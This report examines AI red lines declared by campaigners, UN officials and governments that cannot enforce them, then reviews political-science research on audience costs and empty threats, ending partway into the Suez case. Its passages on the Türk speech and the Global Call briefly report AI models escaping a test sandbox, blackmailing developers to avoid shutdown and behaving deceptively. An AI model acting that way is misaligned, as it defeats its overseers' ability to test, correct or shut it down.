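# Audience costs, empty threats and AI red lines declared by bodies that cannot enforce them

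## AI red lines and the bodies that declare them

An AI red line is a publicly declared limit on what artificial intelligence may do, or on what people may do with it, that the declarer considers unacceptable to cross. Scientists, campaign groups, UN officials, governments and AI companies have declared such limits on matters ranging from nuclear launch decisions to software that copies itself without permission. The phrase is familiar from diplomacy, where a president uses it to warn another country against an act and must then decide how to respond if that country does it anyway. Most of those who declare AI red lines never face that decision, because they have no army, court or regulator to enforce them.

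The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, use the term more narrowly, to mean specific prohibitions that states have agreed among themselves. By that definition, a limit that scientists proclaim and no state accepts is only a proposal. The wider sense, which covers any declared limit with or without a penalty attached, is more useful for asking what happens to people whose limits others ignore. Some of the organisers' examples concern uses, and would forbid giving an AI system nuclear launch authority or running a social scoring scheme with one. Others concern behaviours, and would forbid building a system that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

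In this report, the *issuer* is the person or body that declares a red line. The *addressee* is either the actor whose conduct the issuer wants to limit or the actor the issuer asks to enforce the limit. These are often different parties. For example, a line against self-replicating models would restrain developers such as OpenAI or Google, but campaigners usually address governments, which can make developers comply. An *adopter* is a government, summit or company that commits to a red line that others declared. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, became adopters in 2021 when they approved a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

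A *breach* is an event that meets the wording of a red line. A developer that released a model able to copy itself on to new machines without authorisation would breach the organisers' example of a red line, even if no harm followed. *Enforcement power* is the ability to stop or penalise a breach. The European Union has this power within its territory, where the AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulators can fine companies that ignore the ban.

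### What an issuer can do after a breach

Scientists and campaign groups can publicly identify a breach, explain why it matters and ask a more powerful body to act. Senior Chinese and Western researchers were in this position when they called for limits on autonomous replication in their 2024 Beijing statement. An individual researcher can also resign or refuse to work on a system, though that stops very little if colleagues carry on.

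UN officials can also speak publicly, from a more prominent position, and they can convene meetings. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 with remarks that the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He complained of an experiment on whole societies without a plan or their consent. Member states can use UN bodies in the same way. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), France called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed it. The Council can in principle order sanctions, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based,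 can each veto them.

Governments and companies use summits to record pledges. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and companies pledged in the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Such texts are *soft law*, meaning declarations, principles and pledges without legal force. After a summit, it usually falls to journalists and campaigners to compare the pledges with what the parties do.

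Unlike the bodies described above, governments can pass laws and impose penalties. Their power extends only to activity within their borders and to foreign companies that want to sell in their markets.

Companies can halt their own work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, the company would halt further development of any model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Each company set the line for its own conduct, so it can easily enforce the line or move it.

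### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three organisations backed it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Another 20 groups were partners. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the campaign counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

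Much of the document's weight comes from its signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some people at the companies that a red line would restrain also signed, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Datamation reported in *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* that Altman and Amodei had not endorsed the Call at the time of its launch, although both had backed an earlier statement that the world should treat the risks of AI as a priority. Datamation attributed the difference to the Call's demand for binding international regulation in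 place of voluntary pledges.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is fewer than 250 words long. The signatories list dangers such as engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and mass unemployment. They say that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively while people go on giving them more autonomy, and that many experts expect control to become harder in the coming years. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, one that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

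The Call's signatories drew no particular line. The organisers say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines, and they leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. A company therefore cannot breach the Call by building a dangerous model, though it could breach one of the example lines. The Call does set a deadline, which could be missed.

The other feature is that the signatories ask other people to act and threaten nothing themselves. They don't say what they will do if governments miss the deadline, and they promise no boycott, strike or resignations. They leave all the enforcement to others: a treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. The Call is a sensible demand for enforcement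 power by people who lack it, but it is very different from a president's ultimatum.

The organisers also published a set of next steps that are less ambitious than the Call. They suggest that by the end of 2026, states could initiate a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could issue a joint statement that opens negotiations on a treaty. Either would only begin talks that might lead to the operational agreement with enforcement mechanisms that the Call set as the goal for the same date, and arms control talks often take years. The campaign has therefore had two standards for success from early on, and anyone judging it in January will have to choose one.

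### Where the request stands in December 2026

AI received more official attention at the UN in autumn 2026 than in any earlier season, but no agreement on limits followed. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

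Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to the language of the Call. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and he asked the countries that host AI development, or sit in its supply chains, to agree on international red lines. He also offered something like a line of his own. As Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he said that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Events that fit both descriptions had already happened. In July OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Blackmail had turned up in published evaluations from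 more than one laboratory. Türk asked "where is the action?" about the lack of enforcement, but a High Commissioner has no power to fine anyone.

Two weeks later, on 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). These governments can legislate at home, so they could plausibly adopt a future red line. But neither the United States nor China joined them, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

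The United States responded the next day, at the General Assembly's debate on 22 September. Guterres opened the debate by saying that nobody must ever surrender life-and-death decisions to machines, which was a red line although he did not call it one. Less than an hour later, President Donald Trump used his own speech to reject international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". At the Security Council on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift toward global governance. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the two governments did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents that autumn. The deal is far smaller than what the Call's signatories want.

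Trump questioned the credibility of AI warnings by arguing that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who once said global warming would leave everyone dead in 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the remark to a 2018 UN report and finds that it misstates the report, which put the world about 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming and did not say that everyone would die. Even so, a head of state used an old warning with a date attached to dismiss a new one from different people on another subject.

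Neither Altman nor Amodei signed the Call, but both spoke in favor of international rules at the Security Council. Altman asked for common standards for frontier AI, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In the same month, though, American technology executives agreed with Trump on a voluntary code of conduct, the kind of arrangement the Call's signatories had hoped to go beyond.

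On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, as AFP reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The elements he named did not include a list of prohibitions. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems, and he repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AFP judged that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres leaves office at the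 New Year, so he will no longer be secretary-general if governments miss his deadline in late 2027.

The Global Call's deadline, the end of 2026, is much nearer. In the first week of December, there is no international agreement on AI red lines with enforcement mechanisms, and Guterres's request for a framework by late 2027 suggests that he did not expect one this year. The organisers have come a little closer to their softer goal of a joint statement. The September appeal by more than 20 leaders resembles one, but the leaders called for measures and, according to published accounts, did not open treaty negotiations. A General Assembly resolution could still appear before the end of the year.

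In mid-2026 the organisers were still keeping to the deadline. They reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no endorsement of red lines by the AI summit in India that February, which was one of the steps they had hoped for. News coverage from the autumn carries no later statement from them about the date, though they may have made one. In answer to the American refusal, they point out that the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 came from middle powers and civil society while the largest military powers stayed outside. The precedent shows that a treaty can exist without those powers. It gives less reason to think that such a treaty would bind the AI companies that matter most, because they work under the governments that would be missing.

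Some people have declared limits, others have asked for limits by a fixed date, and the government with the most leverage over the leading American developers has publicly refused. None of them has made a threat, so none has failed to carry one out. A crossed red line or missed deadline may still damage the credibility of the scientists and officials who spoke out, the governments that signed or stayed away, or the next person who tries to draw a red line.

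## Audience costs: how a broken threat is supposed to hurt the person who made it

Research on broken threats grew out of the study of war, where the people making the threats had armies. It centres on the *audience cost*, the support a leader loses at home for making a public threat or promise and not carrying it out, beyond any support lost over the policy outcome itself. If a president lets an invader keep a neighbour's province, some voters will be unhappy whatever the president said beforehand. The audience cost is the extra support the president loses for having promised to stop the invasion. An *empty threat* is one that the speaker does not carry out when its condition arises.

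A leader can benefit from facing this kind of punishment. A government that would never fight has as much reason to threaten war as one that would, so a rival has little reason to believe either. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to argue that a state can make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands. The political scientist James Fearon proposed that voters could tie a leader's hands. His 1994 article is the starting point for nearly all later political science on the subject.

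### From the threat to the punishment

Suppose one country is about to invade a smaller neighbour. To prevent this, the president of a third country publicly threatens to send troops if the invasion goes ahead. If the invading government carries on regardless, the president has to either fight or back down, and citizens who heard the threat can see which the president chose. They punish the president for backing down. They might only think less of the president, but the president could also lose office and, in some countries, go to prison.

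Everyone can foresee the punishment, so it affects the earlier steps even though it comes last. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. In the model, observable military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. The side whose leader would be punished more at home for retreating is less likely to retreat. Fearon inferred that democracies, whose leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences, should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

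In this theory, audience costs have two effects, signalling and lock-in. Signalling works because leaders who don't want to fight have something to lose by bluffing. They therefore bluff less often, which makes a threat evidence that the leader making it is already willing to fight. Lock-in changes what a leader wants to do after making the threat. A leader who would originally have preferred to concede may now prefer to fight, because retreat has become so damaging.

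Leaders can also show that they are serious by sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts with tying hands. The government has spent that money whatever happens next. A leader who ties hands by making a threat in a speech spends almost nothing, and is harmed only after failing to act on it.

### A worked example

Suppose conceding at once is worth 0 to a leader and fighting is worth *w* = −6, because the harm from the war would outweigh the value of the disputed territory. A leader who has made no threat will therefore concede.

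Suppose the leader has publicly threatened to fight and the other side has not given in. Backing down was worth 0 before the threat, but it is now worth −*a*, where *a* is the audience cost. Fighting is still worth −6. If *a* = 2, backing down is worth −2, so the leader backs down and accepts the audience cost. If *a* = 8, backing down is worth −8, so the leader goes to war, even though backing down would have been the better choice without the threat.

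In general, the leader fights if *w* > −*a*. With *w* = −6, the leader switches to fighting once the audience cost exceeds 6. These numbers represent how much the leader minds each outcome, not points in an opinion poll. The condition assumes the speaker has the option to fight, which most bodies that declare AI red lines lack.

The leader with *a* = 8 ends up at −6 and would have done better to say nothing. The threat made sense only if the other side was likely enough to give way. Lock-in is dangerous because a commitment strong enough to make a threat believable can also force the leader into a war if the rival misjudges it, or if the rival's own voters would punish retreat just as severely.

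A second article from the same year, Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), separates the audience cost from other things that change when a state prepares to fight. In its model, a challenger makes a threat, the defender decides whether to mobilise, the challenger decides whether to act, and the defender decides whether to fight. Outcomes are measured from the status quo, so giving up the disputed issue counts as a loss, *v*. Let *w* be the defender's payoff from fighting without having mobilised, *m* the military advantage from mobilising, and *a* the audience cost of backing down after mobilising. A defender that has not mobilised fights if *w* > −*v*. A defender that has mobilised fights if *w* + *m* > −*v* − *a*, or equivalently *w* > −*v* − *a* − *m*. With *v* = 3, *a* = 2 and *m* = 1, mobilising lowers the threshold for fighting from −3 to −6. Two of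 those three points come from the audience cost and one from the military advantage, which a leader who only gives a speech does not get.

### What the target should infer

If the other government knows that *w* = −6, it should believe the threat when it also knows that *a* = 8 and ignore the threat when it knows that *a* = 2. In most crises, though, a government cannot tell how much its rival minds going to war. Suppose it knows only that *w* is between −10 and 0, with every value equally likely. If all leaders made the threat regardless of their *w*, 20% would carry it out when *a* = 2, and 80% when *a* = 8. That difference is entirely due to lock-in, since the leaders are the same in both cases.

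The threat works as a signal because not all leaders make it. A very reluctant leader, with *w* = −10, would back down under either audence cost. If winning without a fight is worth 4, and *q* is the chance that the other side stands firm, a bluff is worth making when 4(1 − *q*) > *aq*, or *q* < 4/(4 + *a*). A larger audience cost therefore discourages bluffing. With *a* = 2, the leader will bluff if *q* is below two-thirds, but with *a* = 8, only if it is below one-third.

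The target can use this to judge how determined the leader is. Suppose that half of all leaders are determined and always make the threat, while the other half are reluctant and make it a quarter of the time. Four out of every five threats then come from determined leaders. A target that initially saw a 50% chance of facing a determined opponent should raise its estimate to 80% when it hears the threat.

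It should not reach 100%, because in the four-step model some reluctant defenders also mobilise in the hope that the challenger will give up, then retreat when it doesn't. Fearon stressed that each side learns something, but not everything, from the other's moves. The target also has to believe that the audience cost exists. If a foreign government thinks American voters forget threats within a week, a presidential speech will not frighten it much, even if that belief is wrong.

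*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) is one test of this side of the theory. The author showed American citizens descriptions of crises with randomly varied features and asked how likely a country was to stand firm. Both public and private threats made the country look more resolute. Public threats did so slightly more, which the author attributes to domestic audience costs. But private threats produced most of the effect without an audience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of voters is the main thing that makes threats believable.

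### Measuring the cost with surveys

If the theory is right, audience costs are hard to observe. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for bluffing will avoid it, so those who get caught will mostly be those who had little to fear. A historian who found that leaders rarely suffered for empty threats could not tell whether audience costs are small or so large that leaders avoid making such threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* therefore describes two debates, one about whether audience costs exist and one about how to test for them.

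For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz told American survey respondents about an invented crisis in which one country had invaded another. He randomly assigned each respondent one of two versions. In one, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to push the invader back by force and then did not do it. The invasion continued in both versions and no American troops went in, so any difference in approval had to come from the broken threat. Tomz also varied details such as the invader's type of government and motive, so that the result would not depend on one particular story.

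*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on the experiment's design, reports that the empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. It also reports that 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. Excluding those who thought the president was incompetent for misreading the situation, the figure was 61%.

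Levy and colleagues ran their own version in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave all respondents the same crisis and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370. Some groups were told that the president sent troops after promising to stay out, a case Tomz had not covered.

| What the president said at first | What the president did | Respondents who approved |
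|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out, after receiving new information | 65% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops, after receiving new information | 51% |

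The standard audience cost is the gap between the first two rows, which is 22 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 30, so the result is compatible with Tomz's. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a later repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021, in which respondents still punished a president who backed down from a threat.

Lock-in depends on the gap between fighting and backing down, rather than the gap between the first two rows, because a leader whose threat has failed can no longer choose to have kept quiet. In this experiment, 53% approved of the president who fought and 29% approved of the one who backed down. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) centres on this comparison, measuring the cost of backing down against all the president's other options, including war. It found that this cost can be so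 large that, in some circumstances, a president would do better politically to fight a war that the country will not win. That is the case of *a* = 8 in the example above, and it suggests that lock-in is at least possible in American politics.

### Why people disapprove

Researchers have reproduced Tomz's result but still disagree about what explains it. Fearon thought citizens would punish a leader for damaging the country's credibility and honour abroad. Other scholars have argued that people take an empty threat as a sign of incompetence, since a capable leader would not have got into that position. Or people may simply dislike anyone who says one thing and does another. These explanations lead to different predictions about when audience costs will appear and whether a leader can escape them.

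In *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether a president could avoid audience costs by justifying the retreat. They told some respondents that the president had dropped a threat after receiving new information that intervention was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval of that president was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who had never got involved, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The justification had eliminated the audience cost. They also found that respondents' opinion of the president's competence was closely related to whether they punished the retreat.

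When Levy and colleagues used the same excuse, the effect was stronger. Approval rose from 29% to 65%, 14 points higher than for the president who stayed out from the beginning. A follow-up survey separated the new intelligence from the experts' agreement, and each reduced the cost on its own. This is a problem for Fearon's theory, because if a leader can get rid of *a* by announcing that the facts have changed, a rival who expects the announcement should not take the original threat very seriously. The experiments probably exaggerate how easy this is, though, because the researchers gave respondents the new information as a fact in the story, while a real president has to persuade people of it as opponents call it an excuse.

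In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger questioned whether the standard comparison, between a president who makes an empty threat and one who stays out, measures inconsistency. The president who made the threat has broken a commitment, but has also threatened war, which some people object to even if no war follows. Kertzer and Brutger therefore divided the penalty into an *inconsistency cost*, for not doing what the leader said, and a *belligerence cost*, for threatening force at all. They could separate the two because their experiment included a president who made the threat and then used force. They concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

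This distinction changes what the model predicts, because a leader incurs the belligerence cost on making the threat and cannot recover it by fighting. Suppose a survey measures the total penalty for an empty threat as 8, of which 3 is for belligerence and 5 is for inconsistency. For the leader with *w* = −6, fighting is worth −6 − 3 = −9 and backing down is worth −5 − 3 = −8. The leader therefore backs down, whereas using the total of 8 for *a* in the condition *w* > −*a* would predict a fight. Only the inconsistency cost belongs in that condition. The belligerence cost works more like the expense of mobilising troops, which may deter leaders who are not serious from making a threat but gives them no extra reason to carry it out.

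Levy and colleagues' figures show little sign of a belligerence cost in their sample. The president who threatened and then fought was about as popular as the president who stayed out, at 53% and 51%. This is only a rough check, because some respondents may have disliked the threat but approved of the intervention, and the two reactions would cancel out. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) cites Kertzer and Brutger's finding that liberals mind inconsistency less than conservatives do, so the size of an audience cost depends partly on which voters a leader relies on.

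William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis made a more radical criticism in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), arguing that the usual survey stories mix several kinds of disapproval and that there is little evidence for the one about national honour. In one test, designed as a placebo, they gave some Americans the usual story about a US president and others the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. Respondents also disapproved of the foreign leader who backed down, which should not have bothered them if their concern was America's reputation. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, but according to Nomikos this was almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out. The result suggests a general dislike of politicians who break their word.

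Their other tests concerned competence. A typical survey story is only a few lines long, so respondents may assume that a president who stayed out had a good reason, or that one who backed down had blundered. To control for these assumptions, Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, staying out became less popular, and the difference between staying out and backing down shrank. Nomikos reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

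This is good evidence that the standard survey story overstates how much inconsistency itself hurts a leader. But incompetence and inconsistency may not be as separate as the argument requires. Nomikos defines competence as a leader's ability to achieve the outcome that the audience prefers or expects. A public threat is one reason an audience expects action, so some people who call the president incompetent for not acting may be reacting to the broken threat.

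If he is right, the cost of an empty threat depends heavily on whether people wanted the leader to carry it out. Nomikos cites a poll at the time which found that only 12% of Americans would support a pre-emptive attack on Iran. A president who threatened one and then backed down would have had little to fear from the other 88%, and the Iranian government could have worked that out.

### Promises to stay out

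If people simply dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises *not* to fight and then does. Abraham Lincoln, for example, declared in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, then ordered an offensive into Virginia that summer. Woodrow Wilson took the United States into the First World War after campaigning on having kept it out. Levy and colleagues call this "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat, and designed their experiment to compare the two.

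Backing in reduced support for the president. Approval was 41% among respondents who read that the president had sent troops after promising to stay out, and 53% among those who read that the president had sent troops after threatening to. This 12-point loss was smaller than the 22-point loss for backing out. A president who cited new information lost almost no support.

Respondents also seem to have judged the two kinds of inconsistency differently. Backing out made them more than 30 percentage points more likely to call the president incompetent, compared with only 8 points for backing in. Both lowered confidence that other countries would believe future American threats and promises by about the same amount, more than 30 points. Levy and colleagues warn against reading too much into these follow-up questions, since respondents may not have distinguished clearly between competence, reputation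 and credibility.

One explanation they offer for the smaller penalty is that a threat usually states what will trigger it. In their story, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued. It did, so anybody could see that the president had not followed through. The promise to stay out had no such condition, and many respondents probably took it to mean staying out for the time being, which made it harder to break. Respondents were also somewhat more inclined to assume, without being told, that a president who backed in had learned something new.

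The 2021 repeat of the experiment greatly weakens this part of the evidence. Respondents were no less supportive of a president who went to war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent, and the paper reporting it concludes that the earlier literature may have overstated the importance of inconsistency. One failed replication doesn't prove that the 2014 result was a fluke, because public feeling about wars changes. But only the penalty for backing out has appeared in both experiments. A company or government that pledges not to build a kind of AI is also promising to refrain. War and research differ greatly, but judging only by these surveys, I would be cautious about assuming that the public will punish a broken pledge of that kind.

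### What a fictional president can and cannot show

These experiments assigned respondents to stories at random, so those who read about the empty threat were on average the same sort of people as those who read about the president who stayed out. The difference in approval must therefore come from the story. The surveys show that an empty threat can lower a president's approval, and the same result has appeared in different samples many years apart.

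In Fearon's model, though, *a* is how much the leader minds losing public support compared with fighting a war, which the 22-point drop in approval doesn't measure. A president near the end of a final term might not mind the loss very much. The surveys also record reactions within minutes of respondents reading the story. By the next election, voters may have forgotten the threat or come to care more about prices and jobs.

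Respondents also find it unusually easy to judge an unnamed president, because they have no party loyalty to protect. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, addressed this by varying the leader's identity in an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition. They found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump, which suggests that the effect does not depend on anonymity. But their respondents read about an invented crisis and had not spent weeks hearing party leaders and commentators interpret it.

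Most of the evidence is also American, and the samples are not always typical of Americans. In the 2014 experiment, 86% of respondents were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. Levy and colleagues did, however, find similar results when they looked at subgroups such as men and women separately. They suggested repeating the work in countries with different political systems and less military power, where people may expect different things of their leaders.

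Fearon's theory requires leaders to foresee the punishment and foreign governments to take it into account. Surveys of ordinary citizens cannot establish either, and this is the largest gap in their evidence. Researchers have to look instead at what governments said and did in real crises, where Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found little sign of the mechanism.

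## Snyder and Borghard's case that empty threats cost little

In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for signs that audience costs had affected what governments did. Snyder is a political scientist at Columbia University, and Borghard was then a doctoral student there. They accept that leaders may sometimes lose a little support for inconsistency, but conclude that audience costs have at most a very small effect on how governments behave in a crisis.

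Like Fearon, Snyder and Borghard count as audience costs only the punishment for breaking a threat, not the punishment for an unpopular policy. Much of their dispute with critics is about whether anyone can separate the two in a real crisis.

### What has to be true for a threat to bind

Snyder and Borghard doubt four assumptions behind Fearon's theory. The first is that leaders want to bind themselves. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences". When they issued a plain ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already resolved to fight.

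Leaders have good reason for this caution, because in a crisis they are still finding out how much the other side will risk, and committing to a war before learning that would be reckless. A vague threat also makes it easier for a government to justify backing down. It can say that the opponent did something slightly different from what the government had warned against, that it won a concession elsewhere, or that boycotting the Olympics was the response it had in mind. Fearon himself acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and later back down, which his signalling model did not predict.

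Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, found a weakness in this argument. If leaders avoid clear commitments because they don't want voters to tie their hands, then breaking a commitment must carry an audience cost. It would also be strange for leaders to fear this cost while their opponents kept failing to notice it. Slantchev was answering the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who had made a similar case, but the point also applies to Snyder and Borghard.

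The objection only partly succeeds, because leaders have other reasons to avoid ultimatums. An ultimatum can make retreat humiliating for the other side or encourage a reckless ally to start a fight. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid bluffing mainly because it is bad policy. Vague language is consistent with either explanation, so it is weak evidence for both.

Fearon's theory also assumes that the public cares whether a leader is consistent, whatever it thinks of the policy itself. Snyder and Borghard find this implausible in most circumstances. A leader who pays attention to public opinion will usually threaten force only when enough people support using it. If the leader then backs down, those people will be angry, but they would have been angry about inaction even without the threat. Snyder and Borghard draw on the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who argued that a democracy's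 threats are most believable when the opposition party supports them, because the target can see that the country is united behind the policy.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, agree that punishment should be rooted in the outcomes citizens want, but add that it need not directly reflect which actions they prefer. This leaves more room for audience costs than Snyder and Borghard allow. Someone who hopes to avoid war might still want voters to punish bluffing if that made future threats more effective and war less likely.

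National honour raises a similar problem, because people may feel humiliated when another country seizes their diplomats or their canal, whether or not their leader made a threat first. Snyder and Borghard cite Thomas Schelling's observation about the game of chicken, that someone who publicly declines an invitation to play has already played. They found plenty of evidence that publics cared about honour, but little that a broken threat made the humiliation worse.

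Finally, the target has to consider what the threatening leader's voters think, conclude that they would punish a retreat because of the broken threat, and judge that the leader fears this. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research which found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than by the pressures on it. A dictator who thinks this way will take the threat as a sign of the president's hostility and miss that voters have made it hard for the president to back down.

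### How they looked for evidence

Snyder and Borghard used a standard catalogue of international crises to find cases after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They then chose the ones that should have been easiest for audience cost theory to explain. They looked for a clear ultimatum, preferably backed by a show of force, or for signs that domestic politics had trapped the leader, such as officials worrying in private about punishment. For each case they read polls, legislative speeches and newspapers from before, during and after the crisis to find out what people objected to.

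Snyder and Borghard found no clear case in which a public opposed military action before a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. Such a case would have been decisive evidence of audience costs. Those voters would have got the policy they preferred, so only the broken threat could explain their anger.

The lack of a decisive case damages the theory less than it may seem to. Schultz had warned of selection effects, because the leaders with most to lose from bluffing seldom do it. Snyder and Borghard reply that a threat can signal resolve only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and that some leaders do get caught. But they also observe that leaders rarely make such threats when the public favours a soft line, so there are very few crises in which a dovish public could have punished a retreat. Those in which a dovish public did see its leader retreat deserve much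 more weight than the failure to find a decisive case.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubted that historical cases could settle the question. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would have good reason not to write the plan down, since the public might not cooperate if it found out. Leaders may not fully understand their own motives either. Gartzke and Lupu also argued that searching for favourable cases tests whether audience costs mattered in particular crises but does not show that leaders are unable to use them. These are strong objections to conclusions about what a leader intended, but they matter less for conclusions about how voters reacted, which historians can check against polls and elections.

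Other researchers have tried to get around selection effects with statistics. They model mathematically how governments bargain, then estimate what size of audience cost would best explain the disputes on record. This lets them estimate costs that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* reports that leaders of all kinds of regime face audience costs, that democratic leaders face larger ones, and that the costs can be large enough to make war preferable to a concession. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates them country by country and finds that a free press and historical rivalries also affect their size. It also finds that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes but discourage others from challenging it, and that the net effect is more peace.

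These results contradict Snyder and Borghard, but they depend on governments bargaining roughly as they do in the model. Snyder and Borghard's main objection is that governments don't bargain this way, because leaders hedge and their opponents misread them. The estimates address the problem of unseen audience costs well, but they are a poor answer to this objection.

### Suez, 1956

The Suez crisis is their clearest example of an ultimatum followed by a retreat. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which had been run by a British and French company. The British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt and give them a pretext to take the canal back. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then told both armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours, and told Egypt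 to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Otherwise they would intervene with "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

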